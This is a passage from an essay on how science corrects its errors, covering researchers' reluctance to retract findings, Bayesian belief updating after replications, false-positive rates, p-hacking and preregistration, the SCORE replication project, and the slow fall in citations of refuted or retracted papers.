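Rohrer and her colleagues also surveyed 316 researchers, mostly from universities in Europe and the United States. Of these, 44 per cent had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. When asked about the case for which they felt most responsible, about half of this group gave questionable research practices, such as *p*-hacking, as the main reason. Only 17 per cent said that their loss of confidence was on the public record, usually in a later paper, a talk or a social media post, where readers of the original article might never see it.

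The researchers recruited people through social media and mailing lists, some of them devoted to research methods, so 44 per cent may be too high for scientists in general. But even this small group included about 38 people who had lost confidence through mistakes they took primary responsibility for. The open call attracted far fewer people, although not everyone will have heard of it.

The original researchers often know things that nobody else can find out, such as which analyses they tried and left out. If they stay silent, other scientists may have to run a whole new study to learn what the researchers could have explained in one paragraph.

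The most common reason for keeping quiet, which 68 per cent gave, was not being sure enough that the finding was wrong. If belief comes in degrees, this is a poor reason, because a researcher whose credence in her result has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5 has something useful to report even though she can't say that the result is false. Some thought that the finding had attracted too little attention to matter (46 per cent), did not want to hurt their co-authors' feelings (33 per cent), or worried about how people would see them (24 per cent).

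### What admitting an error does to a reputation

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, tested whether that last worry is justified. They asked 281 published scientists to imagine that an independent laboratory had tried to repeat a well-regarded finding in a large study and failed. They randomly assigned the scientists to imagine that the finding was either their own or someone else's. Half of each group imagined that the original scientist then wrote online that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect", and the other half imagined that the scientist still thought the effect was real.

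Participants then answered 15 questions about the scientist's reputation, such as whether people would suspect the scientist's other work. They answered on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more damage. Those who imagined the finding was their own expected other scientists to give an average score of 2.87, while those judging somebody else gave an average of 2.24.

Participants judged another scientist less harshly if the scientist admitted being wrong, giving an average of 2.09 compared with 2.38 if not (lower is better). Those who imagined themselves in the same position expected almost no difference, at 2.85 and 2.90, so on the whole they did not expect an admission to hurt or help them.

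The comparison between admitting and not admitting is the stronger result, because participants judged scientists who differed only in what they wrote. The gap between 2.87 and 2.24 is harder to interpret, because some participants answered questions beginning "Other scientists would" and the rest answered questions beginning "I would". People may describe themselves as more forgiving than they are, in which case the worried scientists were closer to the truth. The experiment also used hypothetical situations rather than real decisions such as hiring.

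Scientists' careers seem to suffer after a retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws an article. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* cites an earlier analysis in which authors with a retracted article lost about 10 per cent of the citations to their other work, or 20 per cent if the retraction involved misconduct. An honest scientist who corrects an error might reasonably fear being mistaken for a dishonest one.

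### How far psychologists change their minds

Most scientists who hear about a failed replication had no part in the original study. In *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), McDiarmid measured how much their beliefs change. Psychologists read summaries of up to three published findings that large groups of laboratories were about to test again. For each finding, they estimated the effect's size and the probability that it was more than trivial, meaning at least a tenth of a standard deviation. Some also predicted how their estimates would change after various possible results. Twelve to 18 months later, the participants read the replication results and gave new estimates. The analysis covers 1,096 people.

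McDiarmid compared their answers with those of an ideal Bayesian who started from the same beliefs and trusted the replication. Suppose someone's best guess is an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, and she is 85 per cent confident that the effect is more than trivial. The replication then estimates it at 0.05, with a much smaller margin of error than hers. Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, lowers her best guess to about 0.07 and her confidence to 27 per cent.

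The table gives the average probability that an effect was more than trivial:

| | Before | Predicted | After | Bayesian standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence called for less confidence | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| Evidence called for more confidence | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their beliefs in the right direction and by at least as much as they had predicted. They made about 60 per cent of the change the Bayesian standard required when they should have become less confident, and about 40 per cent when they should have become more confident. They were also slow to accept evidence that supported established findings, so they were not simply clinging to those findings.

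McDiarmid found little sign that people were protecting their favourite findings. Overall, those who most wanted an effect to be real lowered their confidence at least as much as others did, though slightly less than people who had started out equally confident. Participants did not generally become more critical of a replication's methods after an unwelcome result. People who described themselves as intellectually humble changed their confidence slightly more than others did.

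The Bayesian standard may require too large a revision. It allows for chance in the replication but not for a hidden fault, and the physicists who doubted that neutrinos had travelled faster than light were right to allow for one. Even participants who gave the replication the highest ratings for quality and similarity to the original revised too little by this standard, stopping at 17 per cent instead of 4 per cent. But the rating scales had only three points, so someone could choose the top one and still have doubts. Some of the shortfall is probably reasonable caution, but it is hard to say how much.

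The participants also had an advantage over most scientists, because someone paid them to read a clear summary of the new evidence. Outside the experiment, many would never have seen that evidence.

### Errors that scientists accept in advance

Scientists knowingly adopt rules that produce some false findings. Someone testing a drug usually works out how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one she observed. If the answer is less than 5 per cent, she calls the result statistically significant and reports an effect. She will therefore report an effect in about one of every twenty trials of useless drugs.

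She also tries to include enough patients to have a good chance, often 80 per cent, of detecting an effect of the size she cares about. This chance is the test's power, and at 80 per cent she will miss one such effect in five. If she kept the same number of patients but demanded stronger evidence before reporting an effect, she would raise fewer false alarms but miss more drugs that work.

When tests have a 5 per cent rate of false alarms, much more than 5 per cent of the reported effects can be false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. With a power of 80 per cent, they find 80 of those, but they also report effects for 45 of the 900 useless ones. Of their 125 reported effects, 45, or 36 per cent, are false, although everyone followed the rules. If small samples reduce the power to 20 per cent, they find only 20 working drugs, and 69 per cent of the reported effects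 are false. The medical researcher John Ioannidis made this kind of argument famous in 2005.

*P*-hacking makes matters worse. Someone who tests a useless drug against 20 independent symptoms has a 64 per cent chance of at least one significant result. If she reports only that result, her claim has not passed a severe test in Mayo's sense, because a favourable result would probably have turned up even if the drug did nothing. A reader who sees only that result can't tell how many symptoms she tested.

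Researchers can preregister their studies, which means publicly recording their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American trials of heart disease treatments published before 2000 showed a benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials in advance, only 2 did. Other things also changed around that time, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

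Preregistration can't prevent some errors, such as Strand's faulty timer. Psychologists may also undervalue it. Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, asked psychologists to judge a theory from the results of four experiments. The psychologists believed the theory less when they assumed *p*-hacking, but preregistering the replications did not increase their belief.

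The psychologists also tended to underestimate how strongly mixed results can support a theory. Suppose that each of four experiments has a 50 per cent chance of a significant result if the theory is true and a 5 per cent chance if it is false. The chance of exactly two significant results is 37.5 per cent if the theory is true and about 1.4 per cent if it is false, so this result favours the theory by about 28 to 1, even though it may look like a draw. This holds only if the researchers report every experiment they ran.

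The article's abstract originally stated the opposite, that psychologists overestimate the evidence in such cases. More than two years after publication, van den Akker and his co-authors changed "overestimate" to "underestimate" in a *Correction* (2025).

### What happens when others repeat a study

The largest recent project to check published findings, called SCORE, involved 865 researchers and drew on social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results. The researchers used new data to repeat studies from 164 papers, and in 49 per cent of cases they again found a significant effect in the same direction. The typical effect was less than half its original size, with a correlation of 0.10 instead of 0.25.

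Other recent projects had similar or worse results. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports that 14 of 26 experiments replicated. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* reports a replication rate of only 28 per cent for the first large project in that field.

Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) show in *Evaluation of replication success* that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide whether a finding is true. They combined each pair of studies and considered four possible effect sizes (zero, small, medium and large). They found strong evidence of no effect in only 21 per cent of pairs, and of a small, medium or large effect in 56 per cent. In the remaining 23 per cent, the evidence did not clearly favour any of the four. It would therefore be a mistake to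 conclude that half of the findings SCORE tested are false.

*Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, which uses SCORE's success rate for individual claims rather than whole papers, also objects that nobody can call a rate low without saying what an acceptable one would be. The example of the 1,000 drugs supports this. If researchers repeated all 125 trials that reported an effect, using very large samples, they would confirm the 80 drugs that work and perhaps one of the others. The replication rate would be 65 per cent even if nobody had engaged in bad practice. Researchers could raise the rate by testing only ideas that are almost certainly true, but they would learn less.

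The shrinking effects are harder to excuse. If journals published every result, chance would make some original effects too large and others too small, and replications would give about the same average. An average drop of more than half suggests that researchers and journals have favoured the studies in which luck made an effect look large. In the early 1990s, for example, a journal asked Chabris and his co-author to remove an experiment from their chess paper because its result fell just short of significance, and they agreed.

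Scientists can also check a finding by repeating the original analysis on the same data. But SCORE's researchers could obtain the data for only 24 per cent of 600 papers. Exactly the same result came out for 77 per cent of findings when the authors had shared both their data and their computer code, but for only 11 per cent when the researchers had to rebuild the data from public sources. Peirce told inquirers not to block the way of inquiry, and a scientist who keeps her data to herself blocks it even if she never claims to be certain.

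In another part of the project, at least five analysts independently examined the data behind each of 100 papers, using any reasonable methods they chose. They reached the original conclusion 74 per cent of the time, found no clear effect 24 per cent of the time, and found the opposite effect 2 per cent of the time. A published conclusion therefore usually holds when other analysts choose the methods, but a reader who sees only one analysis can't tell whether it would.

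### Whether people stop citing refuted findings

If scientists take failed replications seriously, they should cite the original studies less, or at least mention the failures. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) follows 228 papers and estimates that a published failure to replicate was associated with an average 14 per cent drop in citations over 14 years, with the drop growing over time. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* reports a smaller drop of 5 to 9 per cent among 98 articles, which could have been due to chance. Less than 3 per cent of the papers that cited an original study also cited the replication.

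These estimates are compatible, since a slow decline is hard to detect in a small sample, but neither is impressive. A citation may be critical, but Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* describes research in which only 12 per cent of later papers acknowledged that the finding they cited had failed to replicate.

Retraction has a stronger effect. In *Does Science Self-Correct?*, Clancy reviews research comparing retracted papers with similar papers from the same journals, and reports that citations to the retracted ones drop quickly. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) reports that the most cited papers lose the largest share of their citations after retraction, and that their retractions attract more attention. This is encouraging because errors in well-known papers can mislead the most people.

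But many authors seem not to notice retractions. According to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026), only 5.4 per cent of the passages that cite a biomedical paper after its retraction mention the retraction. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports that about 90 per cent of retracted articles on brain tumours were cited again. That figure includes articles cited only once more, so citations may still have fallen sharply. The delay before retraction is more worrying, because doctors and researchers typically had no official warning for over two years.

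### Slow correction and signs of improvement

In 2012 Ioannidis argued that science does not necessarily correct itself. If nobody tries to repeat a study, or nobody publishes the attempt, a false finding can last indefinitely. Peirce's guarantee also holds only if people keep checking findings.

Scientists have little incentive to check or correct published findings. IFP, a think tank in Washington, notes that they rarely replicate studies and seldom wait for a replication before building on a result. *Reflections on Conducting a Large Replication Project in Sports and Exercise Science* lists the lack of rewards for replication among the project's difficulties. Rohrer and colleagues write that correcting one's own papers takes time from new research, which earns more credit.

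Journals are often slow to act even when someone else has checked the work. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites an analysis of more than 17,000 papers that readers had reported on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Only 21.5 per cent received a correction. Some complaints may have been unfounded, but probably not nearly four fifths of them.

One sign of improvement is that many journals in the social and behavioural sciences now require authors to share their data and code, and some check that the analysis gives the published result. In SCORE, sharing was associated with much higher rates of exact reproduction, though careful researchers may also be more willing to share. The rise in retractions is a weaker sign. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, twice as many as in 2020, but the publisher Hindawi alone accounted for more than 8,000 of the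 2023 retractions, and the rise may reflect more fraud as well as more vigilance.

Ioannidis is right that correction is slow and depends on people who are seldom rewarded for it. But the psychologists in McDiarmid's study changed their minds a great deal when they saw good evidence, so stubbornness does not seem to be the main obstacle. Too often nobody checks a claim, or the results don't reach the people who rely on it. SCORE can't show whether the recent reforms have helped, because the newest papers it tested came out in 2018. Researchers would need to repeat its tests on papers from the 2020s.
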